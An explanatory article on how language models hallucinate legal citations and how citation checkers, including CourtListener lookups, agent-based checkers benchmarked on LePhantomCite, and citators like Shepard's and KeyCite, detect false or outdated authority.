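# AI tools that check legal citations and other professional claims

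## What a citation claims and how it can be false

Lawyers, scientists and doctors support what they write by citing sources such as court decisions, journal articles and clinical trials. Few readers open every source, so most rely on the writer to cite accurately. Generative AI has made this riskier. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent briefs and research summaries, but some of the references in them do not exist, and others do not support the statements they follow. The usual term for such an error is hallucination, which means a statement or reference from an AI model that is false or is not supported by the source it cites.

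A citation checker is software that examines a draft or finished document and reports which citations look wrong. An AI research assistant answers a professional's question and attaches its own citations, which also need checking. Law has an unusually full public record of citation errors because opposing lawyers and judges look up the citations in a filing, and judges write down what they find.

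### The parts of a case citation

American lawyers cite cases in a format that comes from a manual called the Bluebook. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, a Princeton study of AI tools for checking legal filings, reprint part of a brief that cites one decision like this:

> In re United States, 197 F.3d 310, 314 (8th Cir. 1999)

In a second pair of brackets, the brief's writer adds that the court issued a writ of mandamus (an order compelling a lower court or an official to act) to keep the Attorney General and the deputy from testifying. Anyone who writes this line makes several claims.

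| Part | In the example | What the writer asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Case name | In re United States | The decision at this location has this name |
| Volume, reporter, first page | 197 F.3d 310 | A decision begins on page 310 of volume 197 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series |
| Pincite | 314 | The relevant passage is on this exact page |
| Court and year | 8th Cir. 1999 | The federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit decided the case in 1999 |
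| Explanatory parenthetical | The writ barring the testimony | The court really did this |

A citation makes two more assertions that don't appear in the line. One is the proposition, the statement of law or fact in the brief that the lawyer cites the case to support. The other is that the decision still stands, since a lawyer who lists no later history implies that there is none worth mentioning.

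Any of these can be false while the rest are true, and the mistake can be as small as one digit. Liu and colleagues found a brief, written before AI drafting tools arrived, in which the writer had mistyped 276 F.3d 659 as 216 F.3d 659. When a decision never reaches a printed reporter, lawyers cite it by a serial number, such as 2006 WL 644442, from Westlaw or Lexis, the two big subscription databases. A reader without a subscription may have no direct way to look the number up.

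### Five kinds of error, and a sixth

Liu and colleagues used court filings to list five ways AI-written citations go wrong. They later used the list to build LePhantomCite, a test set for citation checkers.

The crudest kind of false citation is the *non-existent citation*. In Sims v. Souily-Lefave, a federal case in Nevada, a plaintiff without a lawyer cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", a case that does not exist.

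In a *case name mismatch*, the citation number is real but belongs to a different case from the one named. An attorney in Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive, in Pennsylvania, cited Tinch v. Video Industrial Services as 2019 WL 1396975 and attributed it to a Pennsylvania state court. That number belongs to Dolberry v. Jakob, which a federal court in New York decided. Someone who checks only that the number is real will miss the error, but comparing the case names will reveal it.

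An *incorrect pincite* gives the right case but the wrong page. Liu and colleagues' example, a filing in SASC v. School Supply Connection in Ohio, fits poorly because the attorney had omitted the pincite altogether, and the court warned that it would disregard case citations without one. A better example from their data is a brief in Gametek v. Zynga, also from before AI drafting, which cited page 67 of the Supreme Court's Benson decision instead of page 68. An error of one page is trivial, but if a pincite to a long opinion is thirty pages off, a judge has to search for a passage that may not be there.

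In a *verbatim misquote*, the words inside the quotation marks do not appear in the cited case. The plaintiff in Harris v. Take-Two Interactive, a Colorado case, quoted the Supreme Court's Chambers v. NASCO as recognising a power of courts "to police themselves and to sanction bad-faith litigation conduct". That quotation is not in the decision, though it sounds like something the Court might have written.

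*Content misrepresentation* is the hardest error to spot from the citation alone, which can be entirely correct. A defence attorney in Jakes v. Youngblood told a Pennsylvania federal court that Blackwell v. Eskin requires a plaintiff to show the precise content and origin of defamatory statements. Blackwell exists, but the opinion contains no such requirement. Liu and colleagues consider this the error most likely to distort a case's outcome. It can also occur when the lawyer starts from real research. Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris who keeps a public database of court decisions on AI errors, records a Kentucky attorney who found cases and then asked ChatGPT to highlight the favourable arguments in them. The court listed three fabricated cases and two misrepresented ones.

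These categories overlap, and others divide them differently. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Lexis plans to use four labels for suspect citations: fictional citation, fictional name on a real citation, fictional quote, and fictional holding, with no separate label for a wrong page.

The Princeton list has a larger gap. It has no category for a real case that is accurately cited and described but is no longer good law. One brief in the dataset cites Fletcher v. District of Columbia, 370 F.3d 1223, and properly adds that the court vacated (cancelled) the judgment after rehearing the case. If the brief had left that out, the name, number, page and holding would still have matched the opinion, and none of the five categories would have applied. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) lists "bad law" as a separate mistake that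 needs a separate remedy, a citator, a service that records how later courts have treated a case. Hicks also reports a test by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

Statutes go out of date as well. Charlotin's database has a category for advice based on repealed law, which includes Lewis v. Eagle County, a Colorado case of November 2025 that ended in a $3,000 fine and $25,000 in costs, though the lawyer's filings also contained four fabricated cases. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) compared 156,650 Thai court decisions with the statute book of September 2026. Just over half of the decisions cite law that the legislature has since amended or repealed, so a model trained on old judgments also learns a lot of superseded law.

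### Why language models make these errors

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text, given what came before. Case citations follow a regular format (two parties, a number, "F.3d", another number, a court, a year), and a model that has read many thousands of them learns it thoroughly. Which numbers belong to which parties is a separate fact about each case. If a case rarely appears in the training text, the model may not have retained that fact, but it can still produce a citation in the correct format, with numbers that may be wrong.

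A model could also decline to answer. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) links hallucination to models' failure to abstain when they are given few facts. It also raises the plausible concern that a user without a lawyer who starts from a mistaken idea of the law may get an answer that builds on it. For historical context, the paper cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time on questions about federal court cases, and Llama 2 88%.

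If models cite sources wrongly because they remember them poorly, they should do worse on court decisions, which are numerous and mostly obscure, than on statutes, which lawyers repeat often. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports such a gap in essay answers from models that have since been replaced, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The models hallucinated 66.9% of their references to precedents, compared with 14.8% of their references to statutes. Putting relevant law into the prompt lowered the hallucination rate from 17.6% to 5.1% for Claude 3 Opus, but only from 11.5% to 10.2% for GPT-4o.

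Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) automates that remedy. The system fetches documents from a database, and the model then writes its answer from them. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* found that legal research products built this way made fewer errors than GPT-4 alone, but still made some. An agent is a model that can take several steps before it answers, such as looking up the number, opening the opinion, searching it for the quoted words, and trying another database if the first has nothing.

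### How often models invent cases

Courts see only the errors that reach them. To measure what the models produce, Liu and colleagues took filings with AI-invented citations, inferred prompts that might have generated those filings, and gave the same 92 prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT. Each model had once been the default for free users, so it was the one a person without a lawyer was likely to use at the time. One prompt sets out a plaintiff's finances and asks for an objection, supported by relevant cases, to a judge's recommendation against waiving court fees.

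The models returned over 8,000 case citations. The researchers looked them up in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database from the nonprofit Free Law Project. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no case matched it or if its case name and number didn't match. For example, one model wrote "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the case at 995 F.2d 348 is Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.

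Early GPT-3.5 models got around 25% of their citations wrong. The error rate fell to 1.23% with the best model of mid-2024, a release of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, the last model in the series. The difference between GPT-5.1 and the August 2024 release of GPT-4o is statistically significant (p = 0.001).

The more citations a document has, the more likely it is to contain at least one invented or misnamed case. For a brief with 20 citations, under the crude assumption that errors are independent, these rates imply a chance of about 22% at 1.23% and about 74% at 6.57%. Newer models also put more citations into each document, which raises the chance further.

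The count leaves out wrong pages, altered quotations, misdescribed holdings and overturned cases, so the true share of faulty citations must be higher, by an amount not measured here. The reason for the rise is also unclear. Newer models cite more obscure cases. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had been cited over 500 times elsewhere, compared with as few as 105 times for GPT-4o. But obscurity probably doesn't fully explain the rise, because the GPT-4o family cited the most obscure cases and had the lowest error rate.

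The series ends in late 2025, and all eight models are now old. *Commit or Abstain?* (October 2026) says the problem has not faded with newer models, but it relies on the same ChatGPT experiment for this claim. Akarajaradwong and colleagues rank 33 models on a newer benchmark for Thai law and also record hallucinated citations. The best model scored 7.78 out of 10 when it could search the statutes, but that score is for its verdicts and reasoning, not for how often it invented citations. The benchmark also deals with sections of statutes, and the Japanese results are a reason not to apply any figure for statutes to case law. This evidence does not show how often the current default chatbots invent American cases.

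### Mata v. Avianca and the court counts

Mata v. Avianca, in the federal court in Manhattan, made the problem famous. Two lawyers had filed a brief full of decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and on June 22, 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned them, writing that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". He attached one of the fake decisions, Varghese v. China Southern Airlines, to his ruling as an appendix, watermarked with an instruction not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis both loaded its full text, with links to other fake cases, and removed it some days later. Until then, a search of either paid database would have turned up a decision that no court had made. By June 2026, other courts had cited Mata 289 times by Lexis's count. Only one had cited Varghese, in a ruling that disciplined another attorney.

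Many similar cases have followed. Charlotin's database listed 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 with licensed lawyers. In Britain, the barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate list, which had reached 100 entries by October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). About 64% of those entries concern people representing themselves, 18% concern lawyers or their firms, and the rest are mixed or unclear.

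These totals can't be converted into an error rate because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-written text. When Charlotin's list stood at 719, Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) noted that this could be called a drop in the ocean of American litigation, but added that the danger lies in the incidents courts fail to detect. A case enters the list only if somebody noticed the error and a court then wrote about it. Invented cases are easier to notice than misdescribed ones, so the lists very likely understate the subtler errors most. Lee's percentages also don't show whether lawyers or laypeople err more often, because the number of AI-assisted filings from each group is unknown.

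Even the case counts are uncertain. In early June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had flagged 889 decisions for suspect citations and Westlaw had flagged 797. Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, but makes some exceptions by personal judgement. Lee also includes suspected and disputed incidents, and warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI. A writer at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) downloaded 117 American entries on lawyers and discarded two because the filers were not lawyers and one because it was a duplicate. The correction is small, but it shows that the entries need to be read before anyone builds statistics on them.

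The trend is also disputed. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating", and Liu and colleagues describe the number of affected filings as growing steadily. The quarterly figures have since fallen. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third, and 117 for the fourth up to late November. The last figure covers only part of a quarter, and Charlotin may yet add older decisions to it. Still, cases fell by nearly a fifth from the first quarter to the third, while AI use among lawyers was rising. Charlotin credits better models and tools, and doubts that the problem was ever major: "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

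Better models could reasonably explain the decline, but so could more careful filers or judges who no longer remark on each incident. The mix of errors may also be changing. Calvert (2026), in *A Ceaseless Struggle*, points to the Fifth Circuit's remark that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law. If so, part of the decline is a shift from errors that courts catch easily to errors they often miss.

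### How to score a checker

A small example is enough to define the rates that measure how well software catches these errors. Suppose a brief contains 100 citations, of which 10 are wrong, and a checker flags 12. Eight of the flagged citations are wrong and four are correct.

Recall is the share of real errors that the checker flags, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of correct citations that it wrongly flags, 4 out of 90, or about 4%. Precision is the share of flags that point to a real error, 8 out of 12, or 67%. Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum:

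F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) ≈ 0.73

Precision and the false-positive rate are easy to confuse, but they can differ greatly for the same tool. In the example, only 4% of the good citations are flagged, yet a third of the flags are false, because good citations outnumber bad ones nine to one. The checker also missed two errors, which are left unmarked along with 86 good citations.

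## Checking that a cited case exists

An existence check compares a citation with a list of real cases to test whether the cited source is real and matches the name given. Invented cases and mismatched names are the easiest citation errors for software to catch because they require only this comparison. It is much harder to decide what to conclude when a citation isn't on the list, because no list of American cases is complete.

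### From the page to the database

CourtListener offers this check for free through an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another), which Free Law Project documents in *Citation Lookup and Verification API*. A developer can send up to 64,000 characters of text, about fifty pages, and receive results for the case citations in it. For people who aren't developers, Hicks describes a web page that looks up one citation at a time and a connector that lets AI assistants search CourtListener. The database had nearly ten million citations when Lissner (2024) announced the service in *Combat Hallucinations and Look Up Citations with our New API*, and it now has 18,119,492.

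A program named Eyecite first finds the citations in the text. According to *eyecite* (2021), the program records the volume, reporter, page, pincite, court and year of each one, plus its "best guess" at the names of the plaintiff and defendant. Names are harder to extract than numbers because they have no fixed form, and a program can't always tell where they begin. Free Law Project's *Eyecite Citation Extractor* lists other forms the program recognises, including statutes, law journals, and the short forms "id." and "supra", which refer back to a source already cited. CourtListener's lookup skips all four, so a clean result for a brief doesn't show whether the statutes and articles it cites exist.

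Eyecite then puts each citation in standard form, changing "576 US 644" to "576 U.S. 644", for example. Writers abbreviate reporters in many ways, and its developers analysed more than 50 million citations to collect the variants. Some abbreviations have several meanings. The "H." in "1 H. 150" could mean Handy's Ohio Reports, the Hawaii Reports or Hill's New York Reports, and two of those series have a case at that volume and page.

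The service looks up the standardised citation and returns one of five codes.

| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | One match | 576 U.S. 644, which is Obergefell v. Hodges |
| 300 | More than one match | 1 H. 150 |
| 400 | Looks like a citation, but the reporter is unknown | 33 Umbrella 422 |
| 404 | Valid form, but nothing in the database | 1 U.S. 200 |
| 429 | Not looked up, because the request was too long | The 251st citation in one request |

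A checking tool has to distinguish between these codes. Code 429 is neither a pass nor a failure, so a tool that receives it has to resend the rest of the brief.

A citation's number can match a real case even if the name is wrong. CourtListener returns the record of the case it found, including the name, but whoever sent the request has to compare the names. CiteCheck AI, a tool from the legal technology company LawDroid that relies on CourtListener, scores the similarity of the two names and requires at least 80%. The journalist Bob Ambrogi ran one of his old briefs through it for LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI, a Fail-Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025). The tool rejected a correct citation to Detroit Free Press Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Justice because the database spells out "United States Department of Justice", which lowered the similarity to 71.7%.

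A lower threshold would have accepted that citation, but it would also accept more wrong names. "United States v. Johnson" and "United States v. Jackson" have different defendants but match in 21 of 24 characters, or 87.5%, so a simple character count would already accept them as a match at an 80% threshold. Expanding abbreviations before comparing, or having a language model judge whether both names refer to the same case, probably works better.

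### An invented citation, step by step

For example, ChatGPT produced the citation "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348, 352–53 (2d Cir. 1993)", which Liu and colleagues traced to Malcolm v. National Gypsum. Extraction yields volume 995, reporter F.2d, first page 348, pincite 352–53, the Second Circuit and the year 1993. The reporter abbreviation is already in standard form.

Page 348 is within the opinion in Malcolm, an asbestos case, but the opinion starts earlier. In the text of Judge McLaughlin's opinion, the marker for page 348 comes after the opening paragraph, and a later asbestos decision from the New York courts cites the case as 995 F2d 346.

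The two pages matter because CourtListener's lookup appears to go by first pages. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 looked up 130 S. Ct. 608, a page inside Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter, and got "not found". The case came up only under its first page, 599. A lookup of 995 F.2d 348 would probably return "not found" too. But someone who opened the printed volume at page 348 would be in the middle of Malcolm and see that the name is wrong.

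Checking only the court and year would not have flagged the citation, since the Second Circuit did decide Malcolm in 1993, but the case names have nothing in common. A careful checker should flag the citation whether it finds a different name or no entry at all. The different name is stronger evidence because it means the checker has found the case that the number actually belongs to, while "not found" means only that one database has no entry.

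### Why a real case can be missing

Commercial publishers assign the citation numbers for most American court decisions, and a free database has to get the numbers from them. Palin (2026), in *Free Law Project Is Scanning America's Case Law*, explains that about 200 programs collect new decisions from court websites almost immediately, but the official volume and page numbers come much later, when a publisher prints the book. Harvard's law library had digitised its printed volumes up to 2018. Free Law Project is now scanning the later ones, and by April 2026 it had scanned over 200,000 pages towards a target of 2.5 million by the fall. Free Law Project's *I can't find something when I search CourtListener. Help?* still describes a gap from about 2018 to the present, so CourtListener may well have the text of a decision from those years without the citation that lawyers use for it.

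Westlaw and Lexis numbers are a larger obstacle. Liu and colleagues extracted 27,949 distinct citations from federal appellate briefs of 2012 to 2021. CourtListener couldn't find 2,854 of them (about 10%), most of which were Westlaw or Lexis numbers. Hardly any of these can have been invented, given the date of the briefs. A tool that treated every failed lookup as a fake case would wrongly flag about one in ten real citations.

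That can be true even though Free Law Project says its database covers more than 99.9% of precedential case law. "Precedential" excludes the many unpublished decisions, which lawyers also cite, usually by a number from a commercial database. CourtListener may also hold such a decision under only its name and docket number.

When Ambrogi tested CiteCheck AI, he added a few fake citations to his brief, and the tool caught them. It also gave the same "not found" message for real cases that had only a Westlaw number. Ambrogi was content with that because he preferred false alarms to missed fakes. His preference is sensible for a lawyer with a Westlaw account, who can check each flagged case in a minute or so, but a person without an account may have no way to check them. A message such as "this database does not cover Westlaw numbers" would be more useful to both.

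Paid databases are more complete than free ones, but they still lack some decisions. *Missing Decisions* (2021) found that in most federal circuits, at least a quarter of the appeals that courts report deciding on the merits, mostly in unpublished decisions, never reach Westlaw or Lexis. Free Law Project notes that Lexis includes thousands of federal orders that Westlaw leaves out, and that no online database has the decisions of American Samoa. PACER, the federal courts' system, charges ten cents a page, so no research service can afford to buy everything in it.

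A *neutral citation* would remove much of the problem. The court assigns the number when it releases the decision, so nobody has to wait for a publisher or copy from one. About 20 American states use them, by Palin's count. According to Access to Law's *Archive for the 'Neutral citations' Category*, many courts that adopted them still require lawyers to give the printed volume and page as well, so lawyers there still depend on the publisher. The reform went much further in Canada and Britain.

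Canada also has a single free database, CanLII, which the country's law societies maintain through their federation. It covers courts in every jurisdiction and is generally complete for decisions after 2001, so if a recent decision is missing, that is fairly good evidence that the case is invented. In O.K. v Southern Ontario Secondary Schools Association (2025), the Human Rights Tribunal of Ontario remarked that a party could verify AI-supplied cases with "a simple search on CanLII". Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, doubt that an American court could reasonably say the same, and the coverage figures support them. They also point out that CanLII does not let AI agents search it, so a Canadian can easily check a case by hand but cannot build a free automatic checker on it.

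### How LePhantomCite plants its errors

When a lookup fails, a fixed program can only report the failure, while an agent can keep looking elsewhere. Liu and colleagues built the LePhantomCite benchmark to measure how much the extra searching helps. It has 1,300 short texts with 4,499 citations, 1,107 of which contain an error.

A thousand of the texts are excerpts from 245 real appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have drafted them with ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in half of the excerpts. The remaining 300 texts come from *Large Legal Fictions*, a 2024 study by Dahl and colleagues in which language models were given a case's citation and had to state its main holding. Liu and colleagues checked all 300 against Westlaw, and only 42 were right.

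| Error | How it got into the benchmark | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A made-up reporter with a random volume and page | 158 |
| Case name mismatch | The name or number of another real case | 189 |
| Incorrect pincite | An earlier page of the same opinion | 177 |
| Verbatim misquote | Synonyms for one or two words in the quotation | 167 |
| Content misrepresentation | A rewritten holding, or a false one from the 2024 study | 416 |

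Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, rewrote the quotations and holdings. The researchers told it to alter holdings by, for example, changing the standard an appeals court uses to review a decision or reversing who has to prove a point. A second legal expert reviewed 40 of the altered holdings and agreed with the labels on 95% of them. When the researchers falsified a name or number, they changed it throughout the brief so that a model couldn't spot the error by comparing two mentions of the same case.

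The non-existent citations planted in the benchmark are easier to spot than many of the fakes that chatbots produce. One is "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183". No reporter is called "Cal. Rptr. 4th", so CourtListener can reject the citation for its reporter alone. Chatbots more often combine a real reporter with wrong numbers, as in the Grand Jury example, and then the checker has to work out whether a failed lookup means a fake case or a gap in the database. The benchmark barely tests this for Westlaw numbers, because the researchers did not alter any citation that CourtListener lacked. It therefore contains little like the false Westlaw number in Bevins v. Colgate-Palmolive.

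### Agents and single-pass models

The researchers kept 390 excerpts, 30% of the total, for testing. They tested each of five models in two ways. In a single pass, the model read the excerpt and listed the errors without looking anything up. As an agent, it had up to 30 steps per excerpt and could look up a citation, search CourtListener by keyword, open an opinion, search inside it, or search the web.

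The agent keeps a written record of every citation, quotation and holding in the excerpt, marks each as correct, hallucinated or pending, and updates the record after each step. It then chooses the step that it expects to reduce its uncertainty most. In the notation of the method, Bayesian optimal experimental design, the quantity to maximise is

EIG(θ | action) = I(θ; observation | action, history)

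Here θ represents which citations are false, and I is mutual information, the amount the next observation is expected to reveal about θ. The model is prompted to estimate which action would be most informative but doesn't calculate I, so the formula serves as guidance. In an earlier design without the written record, the model lost track of its verdicts during long searches.

The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, running Opus 4.8 with web search and a CourtListener connector. All figures are percentages.

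| Model | Agent: recall | Agent: precision | Agent: F1 | Single pass: recall | Single pass: precision | Single pass: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.4 | 40.8 | 55.0 | 58.2 | 36.9 | 45.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9 | 16.9 | 27.0 | 43.5 | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65.0 | 28.9 | 40.0 | 31.5 | 45.9 | 37.4 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.8) | 62.8 | 76.1 | 68.8 | – | – | – |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 55.1 | 21.1 | 30.5 | 30.7 | 14.9 | 20.0 |
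| Qwen3-8B | 41.1 | 12.0 | 18.6 | 35.1 | 14.6 | 20.7 |

Searching a database raised recall for all five models that took both tests, including a 26-point gain for GPT-5. But precision fell for Gemini 2.5 Flash and both Qwen models, meaning a larger share of the citations they flagged were good. F1 scores dropped for Gemini and the smaller Qwen because the loss in precision outweighed the gain in recall.

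GPT-5 caught about five in six errors, but roughly six in ten of its flags were false. Three in four of Claude Code's flags were right, but it missed more than a third of the errors. A court clerk who wants to miss as few errors as possible might prefer GPT-5, but a busy lawyer might stop reading its warnings. In ordinary filings, where far fewer citations are wrong, a larger share of both tools' flags would be false.

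The table compares whole systems, though, so it doesn't show that one model is better than the other. Claude Code used its own agent software and a shorter prompt. GPT-5's prompt included detailed instructions on checking page numbers, which may have helped it check them. The GPT-5 version dates from August 2025, and OpenAI has since released newer models.

### Which errors the agents caught

The benchmark also gives the share of each type of error that the agents caught, again in percentages.

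| Error | GPT-5 | Claude Code (Opus 4.8) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3.6-27B | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100.0 | 93.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 83.9 | 58.1 |
| Case name mismatch | 100.0 | 83.8 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 84.2 | 49.1 |
| Incorrect pincite | 52.8 | 3.6 | 18.9 | 50.9 | 26.4 | 18.9 |
| Verbatim misquote | 95.2 | 71.7 | 78.6 | 64.3 | 42.9 | 31.0 |
| Content misrepresentation | 83.2 | 66.4 | 60.3 | 48.9 | 51.1 | 45.8 |

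Three of the six agents got everything or nearly everything right in the top two rows, which cover whether a cited case exists. GPT-5 caught all the name mismatches, which are harder to spot than the easy fakes because they involve real cases with real numbers. The smallest model missed about half.

Every agent had trouble with wrong pages. A value near Claude Code's reported 3.6% fits its overall recall, though the figure itself looks like a misprint and the margin printed beside it (±14 points) can't be right for a figure that low. By a rough calculation from the percentages, excluding wrong pages would raise Claude Code's recall to about 75% and GPT-5's to about 91%.

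Liu and colleagues blame poor access to page numbers, which for many cases only Westlaw and Lexis have. This is surely part of the explanation, since 19.9% of the opinions that the agents retrieved had no page numbers or no usable text. But about 80% had both, and the best agent still caught only half of the wrong pages. Gemini caught fewer than one in five with the same database. In an earlier blog post, Liu and colleagues reported that GPT-5 caught 18.2%, which they attributed to access and not to the model's ability. The same model later caught 52.8%, so how they set up the test must also matter a good deal.

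### How the agents handled gaps in CourtListener

The test items include 132 correct citations that CourtListener's lookup can't find. Any flag on one of them is a false alarm, so they directly test whether an agent assumes a citation is fake just because the lookup can't find it.

| Model | Good citations flagged, out of 132 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87 | 65.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 82 | 62.1% |
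| Qwen3-8B | 61 | 46.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 54 | 40.9% |
| GPT-5 | 33 | 25.0% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.8) | 14 | about 11% |

Gemini caught every invented case and every wrong name, but it also wrongly flagged two thirds of the real cases that were missing from its database. Its perfect scores on those errors are therefore weak evidence that a lawyer could rely on its warnings.

GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 citations from other sources, left 33 undecided, and did not check some of the rest. One confirmed citation was Walters v. Benedict College, 2006 WL 644442. CourtListener returned "not found", so the agent searched the web and found a federal court document that cites the same case by the same number. A later Google Scholar search found nothing, and the agent rightly didn't treat that as proof that the citation was fake.

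Its reasoning was sound for a case from 2006, but finding the same citation in a second document is becoming weaker evidence that the case exists. It shows only that somebody else has cited the case, and writers now copy invented citations from one another. One court has already cited the fake Varghese decision from the Mata case.

Claude Code mostly avoided false alarms by searching for the opinion's content and accepting the citation if it found the case. This works well because CourtListener often has the text of an opinion without its Westlaw number. However, the method doesn't check the number, so it is likely to miss the error if a lawyer cites a real case with the wrong one.

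### Unfinished checks and human typos

Many of GPT-5's misses were unrelated to legal difficulty. In 36.7% of them, the agent ran out of steps before it had verified the citation. Another 30.6% were reliability failures: the agent stopped early, returned its answer in the wrong format, or overlooked part of what the brief attributed to a case. GPT-5 reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts, often after wasting steps. In 39.7% of its runs, it looked up the same citation more than once. Sometimes it found a quotation, searched again in slightly different words, got nothing, and then treated the first result as doubtful.

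Claude Code repeated itself less, with exact duplicates making up 7.4% of its calls. However, 21.5% of its CourtListener calls were invalid because it guessed how to use the tools before looking up which ones were available.

These problems would probably get worse with whole briefs. The median excerpt has two citations, while the longest brief the researchers collected has over 1,000. GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, or four to five per citation, so a brief with 100 citations would need about 440 steps at the same rate. An agent that stops early can also leave citations unchecked without warning the reader, unless the tool lists the unchecked ones separately.

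Some of GPT-5's apparent false alarms were correct. Liu and colleagues reviewed them and found 17 slips in the original briefs, including "Plyer v. Doe" for Plyler v. Doe, 587 U.S. 460 for 567 U.S. 460, and 624 F.3d for 642 F.3d. Lawyers had filed all of these briefs in federal appeals courts years before AI drafting. One listed slip, "so theoretical and broad" for "so abstract and sweeping", looks more like one of the benchmark's own synonym swaps than a typing error. The researchers corrected the answer key for the slips GPT-5 had found, but they didn't review the other models' flags in the same way, so a genuine typo that only another model noticed would still count as a false alarm.

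The researchers themselves could not tell whether a few of the citations were real. For example, they could not find Ellis v. State, 353 S.E.2 19 (Ga. 1987), in Westlaw, but weren't confident enough to call it non-existent. They gave a model credit for flagging it and did not penalize a model that let it pass.

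## Checking that a case is still good law

A real, correctly cited case can still be useless to a lawyer if later courts have rejected it. Lawyers call a decision *good law* if courts still accept it as authority for the point it decided. Checking this means finding out how later courts treated the decision, and some kinds of treatment are much more serious than others.

| What a later court does | What this means | Is the case still good law? |
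|---|---|---|
| Reverses it | A higher court undoes the result on appeal in the same dispute | No, at least on the point reversed |
| Overrules it | A court in a separate, later case declares that courts should no longer follow it as binding precedent | No, on the point overruled |
| Limits it | The court narrows the rule to fewer situations | Yes, within the narrower range |
| Criticises it | The court calls the reasoning weak but leaves the decision standing | Yes, though it persuades less |
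| Distinguishes it | The court finds that its own facts are different, so the rule doesn't apply to them | Yes |

It also matters which court issued the later decision. *Yellow Flag Fever* (Kirschenfeld, 2016) explains that state courts may have to follow precedent from their own state, but decisions from other states can only persuade them. If a Texas court rejects an Ohio decision, that decision is still good law in Ohio.

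A case can be bad law on one point and still be good law on another. Suppose an appeals court decides two questions in one opinion: that the police could search a car without a warrant, and that the trial judge was right to exclude a late witness. If the state's supreme court later overrules the ruling on car searches, a lawyer can no longer cite the opinion on searches but can still cite it on late witnesses. According to LexisNexis, courts rarely overrule a case on every point, and they often rely on the parts of overruled cases that are still good law.

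A case can also stop being good law without any later court mentioning it. LawShelf, which offers online law courses, gives the example of an appeals court decision, People v. Smith, that relies on an earlier Supreme Court decision, People v. Jones. If the Supreme Court overrules Jones in People v. Johnson, Smith loses its legal basis, but a search for later treatment of Smith may not show this, so the lawyer has to check Jones as well.

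### How a citator works

A citator is the standard tool for checking that a case is still good law. Frank Shepard started what became Shepard's Citations in the 1870s, and Westlaw introduced its competitor, KeyCite, in the 1990s, according to LexisNexis' *Shepard's Outshines KeyCite as Reliable Citation Service for Legal Research*. LexisNexis now owns Shepard's, and Bloomberg Law sells a third citator, BCite.

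For each new decision, the publisher finds every earlier case the court cites, works out how the court treated it, and labels the pair, for example "distinguished by" or "overruled by". Researchers call such a pair a citing relationship. The labels determine a coloured signal beside the older case's name, which a lawyer sees before reading any of the later decisions. Overruling is the most serious treatment, but it is rare and easy to miss. Stanford RegLab's *The Overruling Dataset* reports that under 1% of cases overrule another, usually in a single sentence.

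Editors and software divide this work differently at each company. LexisNexis promises in *Shepard's® Citations Service* that attorney-editors read every case. Kirschenfeld found that these editors choose from a fixed list of phrases, whereas KeyCite takes its descriptions from the opinions' own language. In KeyCite's early days, an algorithm suggested a label and an editor confirmed or rejected it, according to an executive at a rival company in LawSites' *Casetext's Crowdsourced Citator Gains Traction, Passes 34,000 Entries* (2015). Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, describe Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite as all relying on teams of legal editors.

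KeyCite mainly uses a red flag for a case that is no longer good law and a yellow one for some negative treatment. Shepard's has both colours, plus orange for questioned validity, green for positive treatment and blue for analysis. *Shepard's Signal™ vs. Westlaw® KeyCite®* (LexisNexis, 2026) compares the signals on 1,000 cases about the admissibility of evidence. Shepard's marked 2.6% of them red and KeyCite 2.4%. LexisNexis concludes that both find bad law at nearly the same rate, but it counted signals without checking whether they were right. The 24 cases that KeyCite marked red may not all be among the 26 that Shepard's did.

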